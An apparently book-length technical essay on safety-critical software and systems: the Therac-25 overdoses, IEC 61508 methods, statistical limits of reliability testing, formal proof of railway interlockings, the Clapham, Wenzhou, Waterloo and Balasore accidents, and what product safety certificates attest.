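Aviation offers some independent support for the emphasis on specification. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, know of no airliner lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to meet its requirements. But they list accidents in which the software met requirements that were unsafe. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. To prevent deployment in flight, an interlock in its software allowed the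 spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. This delayed the spoilers and reversers when the pilots needed to stop. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

### The Therac-25

Coding errors can also kill. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses that a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine gave to patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

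The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it raised the electron beam's current about a hundredfold and fired the beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main danger was a beam at X-ray strength with no target in its path. On the earlier Therac-20, protective circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this independently of the computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from earlier machines.

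At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made in that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray setting. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator had no way to interpret, and a single keystroke let the treatment continue. Two patients at Tyler received overdoses in this way within a month, and both died.

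A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the software of a Therac-20. When students edited entries quickly, the fault had only blown fuses and tripped breakers, because the hardware interlocks kept the beam off. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence that the software was safe with those interlocks, but AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without all of them.

A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington. The program used a one-byte variable to indicate whether it still had to check the turntable, and any value except zero meant "check". The program added one to the variable on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. A byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in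 the wrong place.

AECL had calculated the risk in 1983 with a fault tree that excluded any remaining programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the problem but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They modified the design and claimed that this improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but the software faults remained and more overdoses followed.

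AECL's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that detects an excessive dose and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner say it acts like an interlock, because it protects against many hardware and software errors without anyone having to predict them.

The case has limits as evidence. No authority officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner also consider the coding errors unusual, because most computer-related accidents stem from mistaken or missing requirements. Hardware backups have also become a less clear-cut remedy, because software often controls those that remain, as Leveson observed thirty years later in *The Therac-25*.

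### What IEC 61508-3 asks of software

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, tries to prevent such errors by regulating how people work. Developers have to write down the software's safety requirements, derive a design from them, and check the result of each stage against the previous one. They then test the modules, the assembled program and the complete system. Tables in the standard grade dozens of techniques by SIL. A few entries show the pattern:

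| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal methods for requirements, such as standard diagrams | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Formal methods for requirements | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
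| Formal proof in verification | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

The standard highly recommends formal methods only at the highest level, which few industrial safety functions need. These methods use mathematical logic to state what a system must do and to prove that a design or program does it. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to give reasons.

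Ladkin objects in *The Use of Formal Methods* that the term "formal methods" covers a whole class of techniques, so a developer can claim to have used them while establishing very little. For example, a summer intern might use a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. That proof would not cover the code. The intern may also have misstated the requirements, or the developers may have changed the design afterwards.

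Ladkin wants the standard to require specific results instead. The first is an unambiguous specification that somebody has checked for contradictions. A rule such as "keep the guard locked until the rotor stops" would be too ambiguous, because it doesn't define what speed counts as stopped or what happens if the speed sensor fails. Developers would then have to show that the design meets the specification, the source code meets the design, and the compiled program matches the source code. They would also have to show that run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, cannot contribute to a dangerous failure. Railway engineers already prove such properties for signalling logic.

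The standard also covers modifications, the second-largest group in HSE's analysis. Before changing the software, somebody has to work out which safety functions the change could affect, then return to the earliest stage of development it touches. Suppose a technician raises a trip temperature from 180 to 190 °C to stop spurious trips. The designers may have chosen 180 °C because the valve takes 20 seconds to close and the vessel heats by 1 °C per second. If the vessel fails at 205 °C, the valve now finishes closing five seconds too late. A proof test would miss this error because the function would still trip at its new setting.

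### Whether the methods lower failure rates

Each SIL in IEC 61508 has a target failure rate, but *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) notes that the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves it. The standard relies on its recommended methods, and evidence that these work is scarce. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) calls it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what reliability a developer may claim for following it. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

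The best argument for such standards is the aviation record. Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, and a world fleet of about 27,000 commercial jets. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by arguments of this kind. Careful developers may both follow the standard and write safe software, so their care could explain the record. Assessors also differ in how strictly they apply a standard, and a method that suited earlier aircraft may be inadequate for more complex ones. Graydon and Holloway accept that a standard might help indirectly, by keeping incompetent firms out or giving certifiers the power to insist on a safer design.

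Controlled comparisons of verification methods are rare. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial at Warwick University on automotive software with 48 planted errors. A human reviewer, a user of a commercial verification tool and a user of a formal-methods tool each found all 48. The formal tool also revealed an unplanted error and took 60 to 80 per cent less time. Tudor works for the company that makes the formal tool. The trial suggests that formal methods can save labour, but it is weak evidence that they make the finished software safer, because all three processes found every planted error.

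A reasonable reading is that the methods do remove faults, but that nobody has measured their effect well enough to justify the failure rates in the SIL table. This reading agrees with Bishop's criticism.

### How much testing would be enough

If the process cannot establish a failure rate, testing might. Suppose a function fails on a fraction p of demands and each demand is independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

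(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

To be 99 per cent confident that p is below some limit, the tester needs enough successes that a function at the limit would have had only a 1 per cent chance of achieving them. This gives

n ≈ ln(100) / p ≈ 4.6 / p.

A limit of one failure in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 tests, all of which must represent real demands and succeed. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figure, and 30,000 for 95 per cent confidence. At one simulated demand a minute, 46,000 tests take about a month.

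If one test fails, the tester can still reach 99 per cent confidence by extending the series to about 66,000 tests, as long as nobody changes the program. But developers normally correct the fault, and the tester must then restart the count because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

Functions in continuous use are much harder to test. Showing by testing that a function meets the upper limit of the SIL 3 band, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, takes 46 million hours without failure, or about five years on 1,000 machines. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

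They then reject two possible workarounds. The first is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, five corrections reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other way around this limit is to run several versions of the program and multiply their failure probabilities. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they instead fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system a thousand times safer than it is. Knight and Leveson could detect dependence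 between their students' programs only because those programs failed fairly often.

Butler and Finelli's calculations leave an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, which include many interlocks. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli exclude such slow systems because their subject is real-time control.

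Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a perfect test. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Without a strong prior belief in a system's reliability, the chance that 1,000 hours without a failure will be followed by another 1,000 is only one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. Past projects rarely justify such a belief. If a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed again, or about an 8 per cent chance of failure.

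None of this sets a universal limit. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini corrected readers who thought they had named one, and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. Testing works for modest targets. The software-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, because a hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

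A more recent idea is to treat good development practice as evidence that a program has no faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose to test a theory that combines such evidence with failure-free operation. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program is fault-free, and it then handles 10,000 demands correctly. The probability that it fails at least once in the next 10,000 demands is at most 2.6 per cent, however often it would fail if it were faulty. An assessor who started with no opinion about the program would put that probability at 50 per cent. The lower figure depends on the initial 90 per cent confidence, which is hard to defend because evidence about development methods is scarce.

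### The proven-in-use argument

Suppliers also argue that their customers have already done the testing. A controller or operating system may have run for a total of 100 million hours across thousands of sites, more than twice what the SIL 3 calculation requires. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers want simply to enter such totals in the formula.

Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the formula holds only if the record contains every failure and the new use supplies inputs with exactly the same distribution as the old. Some programs stop performing their normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred on the old sites but occasionally occurs on the new one, the record cannot predict how reliable the program will be there. Unknown dependencies are another danger. One developer assured assessors that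 a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but when the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical claims about software, including this one. In their hypothetical example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020. Adding up short runs on many machines can also mislead, because a million copies that each run for an hour provide no evidence about the second hour.

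Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples break the statistical model's conditions, so they show misuse of the model rather than a flaw in it. Littlewood and Strigini agree, and think the model is reasonable for reactor protection, where demands are so far apart that one is unlikely to influence the next. The two sides nearly agree about simple interlocks. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model might suit a software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs and so could not have a counter that overflows on the 256th pass.

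Complete failure records are hard to obtain even for such an interlock if other protection catches its failures. When the Therac-20's software set the machine up wrongly, the hardware stopped the beam and the staff replaced a fuse. A proven-in-use record for the software would have had to count each blown fuse as a dangerous failure.

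## Railway interlockings and their formal verification

Railway engineers avoid some of the limits of testing by proving mathematically that their safety logic is correct. Much of this work concerns interlockings, the systems that keep trains off conflicting paths at stations and junctions. Interlockings suit proof because most of their conditions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section of track is empty. Railways have used proved software for more than 25 years, and official inquiries have examined several serious signalling accidents in detail, so researchers can compare what the proofs cover with what has gone wrong.

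### How an interlocking sets a route

Points are the movable rails that direct a train where tracks divide. A route is the path from one signal to the next, including any points along it. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) explains how signallers set routes at that station. The signaller presses two buttons on a panel, one for the start and one for the end. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in use, moves the points and locks them. Detectors on the points let current flow only when the rails are in the correct position, and the signal should turn green only after the interlocking has received that current. Designers list the conditions for each route in documents called control tables.

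The interlocking also has to detect trains, usually with track circuits. In a track circuit, a small current flows through the rails of a section and holds a relay closed. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the interlocking treats the section as occupied. A power cut or a broken wire also opens the relay, so the track circuit is another de-energise-to-trip design.

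The basic rule is that a signal clears only when its route is set, locked and free. This means the points are in the right positions, neither a signaller nor a conflicting route can move them, and no other train is in the way. The lock must last until the train has crossed the points, because turning the signal back to red does not stop a train that has already passed it.

### From levers to site data

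In the nineteenth century, signallers moved points and signals with levers. Notched metal bars between the levers blocked conflicting movements. Relays later replaced the bars. The interlocking at Waterloo, which entered service in 1990, consists of relays whose contacts form the logic, so changing a rule means changing the wiring.

British Rail and two manufacturers moved interlocking logic into software in the 1980s. Their Solid State Interlocking ran on three processors with two-out-of-three voting. Modern interlockings combine a general program with site-specific data that describe the track layout and the conditions for each route. Suppliers can therefore use one program at many stations, but each new station needs new data, which may contain errors. If an engineer leaves a track section out of a route's conditions, the signal may turn green while a train is on that section.

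### A proof for a small junction

Suppose a branch line joins a main line at one set of points. Signal 1 controls the main line and signal 2 the branch. Route 1 needs the points in their normal position, route 2 needs them reversed, and both routes use the same track section. The interlocking follows these rules:

- It locks a route on request if the other route is unlocked and the section is free.
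- It moves the points to suit a route if that route is locked and the section is free.
- It turns a signal green if its route is locked, the points suit that route and the section is free.
- It turns both signals red when a train enters the section.
- It unlocks the route when the train leaves the section.

The safety property has three parts, in which → means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

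green₁ → (locked₁ ∧ normal ∧ free)

green₂ → (locked₂ ∧ reverse ∧ free)

¬(locked₁ ∧ locked₂)

Together these rule out two green signals at once, because both routes would have to be locked.

A model checker is a program that explores every state the rules allow the system to reach from an initial state. This junction has six on-off values (two locks, two signals, the position of the points and whether the section is free), which gives 64 combinations. If the junction starts with both routes unlocked and both signals red, and trains enter only on green, ten of these combinations can occur. The model checker confirms that the property holds in all ten.

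The same conclusion can be proved by induction, without listing the states. The property must hold at the start, and every rule must preserve it. The riskiest step is moving the points to reverse, because this would be dangerous if signal 1 were green. But the interlocking moves them to reverse only when route 2 is locked. Since the two routes cannot be locked at the same time, route 1 is unlocked, so signal 1 must be red. The other rules are easier to check. For example, turning a signal green requires exactly the conditions that the property demands.

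Engineers can automate the argument with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They use it to search for a state in which the property holds but fails one step later. If no such state exists, and the property holds at the start, the proof is complete.

Induction can also raise false alarms. Suppose the engineers try to prove only that the two signals are never green together. The solver may return a state in which signal 2 is green while route 1 is locked and the points are normal. Only one signal is green, but the interlocking could now turn signal 1 green as well. The real system can never reach that state, but the simpler property does not exclude it. One remedy is to add the missing facts about locks and points, as the three-part property does. Another is k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for several steps in a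 row and so excludes many impossible states.

Now suppose the designer forgets one condition, and the interlocking can lock route 2 without checking route 1. The model checker finds a failure in four steps:

1. The signaller requests route 1, and the interlocking locks it.
2. Signal 1 turns green.
3. The signaller requests route 2, and the interlocking locks that too.
4. The points move to reverse while signal 1 is still green.

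One step later, signal 2 can also turn green. Ordinary tests could easily miss this error, because each route works correctly by itself and the interlocking fails only when route 1 is set before route 2. A station with 200 routes has 39,800 ordered pairs, and some errors may appear only with three or more routes.

Besides proving the safety property, engineers have to check that trains can get through, because an interlocking that kept both signals red forever would satisfy all three parts of the property.

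### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

*25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes how the Paris transport operator came to rely on proof. In the 1980s its suburban line RER A was about to get SACEM, a computer system that protects trains. The software had more than 60,000 lines and had gone through a rigorous development process, but doubts about its safety remained. Engineers working with the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial therefore wrote a formal model of the finished code. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the system entered service in 1989.

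RATP then helped turn Abrial's next method, the B method, into an industrial tool. Developers start with an abstract specification that includes the safety properties, and add detail in stages until a translator can produce ordinary program code. At each stage the tool generates proof obligations, which are small theorems that the developers must prove. In the junction example, one obligation would be that moving the points preserves the safety property. Proofs of other obligations show that the more detailed version does nothing the abstract version forbids.

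The first large application was the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998. The proved software controls how far and how fast each train may travel, while a separate interlocking sets the routes. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports more than 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines in the programming language Ada. Bonvoisin reports 150,000 lines of Ada, so the two accounts may count different parts of the system.

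*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* reports that nobody detected a bug after the proofs, either in testing or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports more than 25 years of reliable operation. CLEARSY sells the B tool and so has an interest in this record, but RATP has kept using the method, including on other lines in 2011 and 2013.

The railway record is impressive, but as in aviation, careful developers may account for it as much as their methods do, and nobody built the same system by conventional means for comparison. SACEM provides more direct evidence because the formal model exposed faults that a rigorous conventional process had missed, although a second conventional review might have found some of them.

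### Proving interlockings

RATP considered the B method when it began replacing its relay interlockings in 2001, but decided against it because signalling engineers found B too far from their usual way of working and no supplier was using it for interlockings. The new computer interlockings instead used logic written as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur. Engineers checked these with a commercial proof tool, Prover Certifier. Between 2009 and 2013, the proofs became part of the safety case for interlockings at several places, including Château de Vincennes and Mairie de Montrouge.

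Since 2010 RATP has also run its own proofs on suppliers' finished software. Its method, called PERF, translates the software into a formal model, adds the safety requirements and assumptions about the operating environment, and applies a SAT solver with k-induction. The check is independent of the supplier's validation. Bonvoisin reports that PERF has revealed unexpected unsafe scenarios. Engineers can also repeat the proof quickly after a change, which is valuable because modifications cause many systematic failures.

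Engineers can apply formal proof to relay circuits as well as software. RATP came to see its computer interlockings as a poor long-term choice, because the computers would last no more than 20 years and tied RATP to one supplier. It began developing a hybrid design with new safety relays and adapting PERF to check relay circuit diagrams.

### Checking the data for each site

A proof of the general program does not make an interlocking safe if the site data are wrong. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes a way to check both together. A tool converts the station's data into a model of the interlocking. Engineers add a model of how trains move over the track and derive the safety properties from the layout and the signalling rules. A model checker then looks for a sequence of events that violates one of these properties.

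Model checking worked for a small Belgian station but not for larger ones, because the number of states grows too fast. A station with 100 on-off values has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) therefore splits a large station into components and verifies each one separately. When the researchers deliberately put errors into the data, the model checker produced counterexamples.

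When engineers verify a station in parts, each part's proof depends on how the neighbouring parts behave. For example, the proof for one end of the station may assume that the other end never sends a train towards an occupied platform. The engineers then also have to prove that the other end satisfies this assumption.

*Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016) gives a weaker result in order to cover the whole station. It simulates random train movements and estimates the interlocking's reliability at a chosen level of confidence. By the testing formula given earlier, about 46,000 simulations without a violation would show with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 such simulations goes wrong. An error that needs a rare sequence of events could still be present. One advantage of the simulations is that they also show whether trains get stuck.

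RATP checks site data with the OVADO tool. Engineers write the rules that the data must satisfy in the B language, and OVADO tests the data against them without needing to explore sequences of events. A rule might require every route's list of track sections to be continuous. OVADO also checks the supplier's conversion of the data into the form the software uses, since an error there would invalidate the earlier checks.

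Recent research aims to make such checks less laborious and easier to understand. *Why does it fail?* (2026) states the safety condition once in general terms and applies it to a particular railway by adding a description of the layout. It also addresses engineers' need for an explanation when a proof fails. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) presents an industrial process for checking the data of the European Train Control System, and a plan for adding language models to it. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) cites several recent Italian projects, one of which used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, for a parameterised proof of a railway protection system. A parameterised proof covers a family of systems, so engineers do not have to start again for each layout.

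### What the railway standards ask for

EN 50128 has long been the European standard for railway signalling software. Bonvoisin notes that it highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, whereas IEC 61508 does so only at SIL 4. In 2023 the European standards body CENELEC published a successor, EN 50716, which also replaces a separate standard for software on trains. The new standard still grades techniques by SIL.

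Ladkin's objection to IEC 61508 also applies to these standards, because they do not list the properties an interlocking must satisfy. Customers can ask for more than the standards require, and RATP has encouraged formal methods through its calls for tender. French rules have required an independent assessor since 2002, but RATP still carries out its own assessments.

### What a proof assumes

The junction proof shows that the rules keep the signals safe if certain facts about the railway are true. Each of these assumptions can fail:

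| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The list of safety properties is complete | Nobody required the points to stay still under a train |
| Track circuits detect every train | Rust on a little-used track insulates the wheels from the rails |
| The wiring matches the drawings | An extra wire feeds current to a relay |
| The compiler translates the program correctly | The machine code omits a check |
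| The site data match the real track | The data leave out a new set of points |

Engineers can check some of these assumptions. OVADO, for instance, compares site data with safety rules, and PERF can prove that the source code matches the model it came from. SACEM ran on a coded processor, which attaches a check code to each value so that many calculation errors produce an invalid code. However, a proof about a drawing cannot establish that the installer followed it.

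Assumptions about people can also hide errors in the logic. Suppose the designer of the junction removes the check for a free section from the rules for locking routes and moving points. If the model lets trains enter only on green, a model checker can still prove that the points never move under a train, because every train in the model has a locked route that keeps the points still. But if a real driver passes signal 1 at red and stops on the points with no route locked, the points will move under the train when the signaller requests route 2. British drivers pass about 300 red signals a year, so a safe model has to include trains that pass signals at red.

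### Four signalling accidents

In each of the accidents at Clapham Junction, Wenzhou, Waterloo and Balasore, a signal let a train proceed when it should have stopped, and the logic had received false information about the track or the points. These accidents cannot show how often proof helps, because they are prominent cases rather than a random sample, and inquiries do not cover accidents that proofs prevented.

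#### Clapham Junction, 1988

On 12 December 1988 a passenger train hit the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London. According to RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), a statement by Britain's chief rail accident inspector, the crash killed 35 people and injured 484, and its immediate cause was a signalling technician's poor working practice. During rewiring, the technician had left an old wire in place. It touched a terminal and fed current to a relay that should have opened when a train occupied the track, so the signal behind the stationary train let the next one through. The wider causes included serious deficiencies in how the railway managed design, testing and commissioning. RAIB's *Report 15/2017* (2017) adds that in parts of the railway people routinely worked for weeks without a day off.

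Proof of the logic would not have prevented this collision, because the wire was not part of the design. To find it, somebody had to compare the installed wiring with the drawings. Current British rules require three kinds of test, each done by different people. Verification testers compare relays and wires with the drawings by eye, functional testers check that the circuits work as drawn, and principles testers check the result against their knowledge of signalling.

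#### Wenzhou, 2011

On 23 July 2011 lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou in eastern China. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the official report, a blown fuse led to a false green signal. The equipment kept using readings from before the fuse failed, which showed the track as empty. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed the false green.

The faulty signalling also stopped train D3115 on a section where the track circuit could not detect it. The driver tried but failed to reach the dispatcher by radio. The control-room display showed the line as clear, and the dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, sent train D301 along the same track. After more than seven minutes D3115 started moving again and reappeared on the display, but D301 hit it less than a minute later. Han (2012) reports 40 dead and 172 injured.

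Proof had a better chance of preventing this accident than the other three. *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System* (Cai and Wu, 2013) cites the official finding that the software did not go to a safe state correctly under abnormal conditions. A suitable property would require the system to treat a section as occupied whenever its readings stop updating. A model checker could then have found the fault if the model allowed readings to stop, but a proof that assumed every reading was current would have missed it.

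The proof would also have had to cover the installed software, which Cai and Wu report did not match the design documents. Ordinary testing might have been enough. The equipment was nominally SIL 4, but according to Han, the developer had no formal team for it and did not assess or test it thoroughly, and the railway ministry allowed its installation before sufficient testing.

#### Waterloo, 2017

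The collision at Waterloo on 15 August 2017 began with a test desk. Engineers enlarging the station used it to simulate the signals that the interlocking normally receives from the track. The desk had 255 switches and 664 wires connected to the interlocking. It worked correctly when installed in August 2016, but in June 2017 engineers changed the detection circuits for one set of points, numbered 1524. The design process for the desk had not allowed for such later changes.

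These points had three pairs of movable ends, which were supposed to move together. On 13 August a tester found that the desk could no longer simulate one pair correctly. A colleague in the relay room devised a solution, and somebody added temporary wiring without the required checks. The display then showed the expected result, so the problem appeared solved. The wiring was still there when the line reopened at 4.42 a.m. on 15 August.

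An hour later, the driver of a passenger train had a green signal and the signaller's panel showed a safe route, but one pair of point ends was lying about midway between its two positions. The driver noticed and braked, but the train hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. RAIB reports no injuries. Two earlier trains had crossed the same points from the opposite direction without warning, because their wheels pushed the rails towards the correct position.

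Proving the interlocking's logic correct would not have prevented the collision, because the temporary wiring gave the interlocking false information about the points. A formal check of the circuit diagrams in June might have exposed the conflict with the test desk, but only if the diagrams included the desk's permanently connected wires, as Network Rail's rules required. Physically securing the points in the correct position, a simpler measure, could also have prevented the accident. The project had decided to do this, but nobody carried it out.

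#### Balasore, 2023

On 2 June 2023 the Coromandel Express received a green signal for the main line at Bahanaga Bazar station, near Balasore in eastern India, but the points were set for a loop line where a goods train was standing. Frontline reports that the express hit the goods train at 128 km/h. Derailed coaches then struck the end of a third train. The Ministry of Railways' *Inquiry Report on Balasore Train Accident* (2023) lists 295 dead and 176 seriously injured.

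The official inquiry blamed faulty changes to the signalling circuits, some made in the past and others during work on a level-crossing barrier. Business Standard's *'Lapses at multiple levels'* reports that wrongly labelled wires in a trackside box led to a mix-up, which fed the electronic interlocking false information about the points. ThePrint adds that the field team had not received an approved circuit diagram for the station. The diagram they had could not be followed completely at the site, and the inquiry objected to leaving the necessary alterations to field supervisors.

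In May 2022, wrong wiring and a cable fault had sent a train along the wrong route at another station in the same division. The inquiry concluded that corrective action after that incident would have prevented the Balasore accident. It also found that the station master had not reported repeated odd behaviour by the points, and that a report could have led technicians to the false feed. In *Odisha Train Accident*, Biswas lists the inquiry's recommendations, which include updating the wiring diagrams and having a separate team test modified circuits before reconnecting them.

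A proof that assumed correct information about the points would not have prevented this accident. A proof of the circuit diagram would not have been enough either, because the field supervisors altered the wiring to suit the site.

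## Certification bodies and what their certificates attest

Few buyers of a safety controller can examine its circuits or source code. Most rely on a certificate, in which an outside organisation declares that the product meets a standard. The certificate may be the only evidence of quality a plant's designers see, so they need to know what the certifier examined, under what conditions the result holds and who paid for the assessment.

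### Who issues certificates

The best-known certifiers are the German TÜV companies. They grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers, and TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD now compete with one another. Others include UL, an American testing company, and exida, which specialises in functional safety. IEC publishes the standard, IEC 61508, but certifies nothing. In the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), it disclaims responsibility for the work of certification bodies.

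National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany, UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. Under this standard, a certifier may not design a product it certifies or advise on its design, and someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision. Accreditors review only a sample of each certifier's work, so accreditation is better evidence of a sound procedure than of a correct result in any one case.

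A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out the assessments EU law requires for certain products. The same company can be a notified body for medical devices and also sell voluntary certificates for valves.

### What the law requires and what buyers ask for

EU law lets the makers of most machines assess their own products and attach the CE mark. The Machinery Directive of 2006 lists riskier products, including hand-fed presses and logic units that carry out safety functions. Makers can still assess these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its legal requirements. Otherwise a notified body must assess them. A successor regulation, adopted in 2023, makes outside assessment compulsory for a few products, including safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

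IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, as Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) points out, so following it creates no legal presumption that a product is safe. Demand for IEC 61508 certificates comes mainly from buyers. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, accepts devices developed under IEC 61508 but also lets a plant rely on its own record of using a device. A certificate saves the plant from compiling that record. Instead of seeking certification, a manufacturer can lodge a self-declaration with an appointed body under the British CASS scheme, according to The 61508 Association, so that users know the declaration is available.

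Trade unions have argued for more compulsory checks. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Machine injuries increase after cut to safety checks* reports that machine injuries in the EU rose from 75,255 in 2014 to 80,326 in 2019, after a 2006 reform removed a requirement for third-party checks. These figures are weak evidence that the reform caused the increase. They start eight years after it, and injuries rose by about 13,800 in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands combined but fell by about 18 per cent in the rest of the EU under the same rules.

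### Reading a certificate

A certificate for a shutdown valve usually runs to a page or two. The entries below are illustrative, but the headings are typical.

| Line | Example entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Ball valve with spring-return actuator, 2 to 12 inches | A 16-inch valve is not covered |
| Standard | IEC 61508:2010, parts 1 and 2 | The software part does not apply, because the valve has no software |
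| Safety function | Closes when power is removed | The certificate does not cover opening on demand or sealing tightly |
| Systematic capability | SC 3 | The development process met the requirements for functions up to SIL 3 |
| Architecture | SIL 2 with one valve, SIL 3 with two | A SIL 3 function needs a second valve |
| Dangerous undetected failures | 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | An estimate for the stated service conditions |
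| Proof test | Full stroke every 12 months | PFDavg is higher if tests are less frequent |
| Conditions | Safety manual, version 3; clean gas; −20 to 60 °C | The results do not apply to dirty gas or a colder site |
| Expiry | Five years from issue | The certifier must review the product before renewing |

A certificate for a safety PLC also lists hardware modules and firmware versions. If the manufacturer releases new firmware to correct an error, the certificate does not cover the new version until the certifier adds it. A plant may then have to choose between certified firmware with a known error and corrected firmware awaiting approval.

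The safety manual contains most of the certificate's conditions. It might require the user to replace a seal every eight years, set a discrepancy time below 500 milliseconds or respond to a diagnostic alarm within a day. A buyer who never reads the manual has no reason to expect the certified performance.

An SC 3 entry on the systematic capability line records that the developer used the prescribed methods with the prescribed rigour. It is not a measured failure rate. In the draft third edition, IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still allows a developer who has met all the standard's requirements to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate. Bishop, Ladkin and Littlewood asked whether the prescribed methods deliver that rate for software.

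Security is another gap. The draft requires designers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves the precautions to other standards. In 2017, attackers tampered with a certified safety controller.

### Why a certified device does not make a certified function

Suppliers might advertise the valve in the table as "SIL 3 certified", because its systematic capability is SC 3. With yearly tests its PFDavg is

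6 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻³,

but a SIL 3 function as a whole may have at most 10⁻³. The valve alone uses more than two and a half times the allowance for the sensor, logic and valve together. Two such valves in series, with a β of 10 per cent, bring the figure down to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which leaves room for the other parts.

The PFDavg values of the parts add up, so devices that each fall in the SIL 3 band can together make only a SIL 2 function. The certifier of a single device cannot prevent this, because it does not know which other devices the designer will choose.

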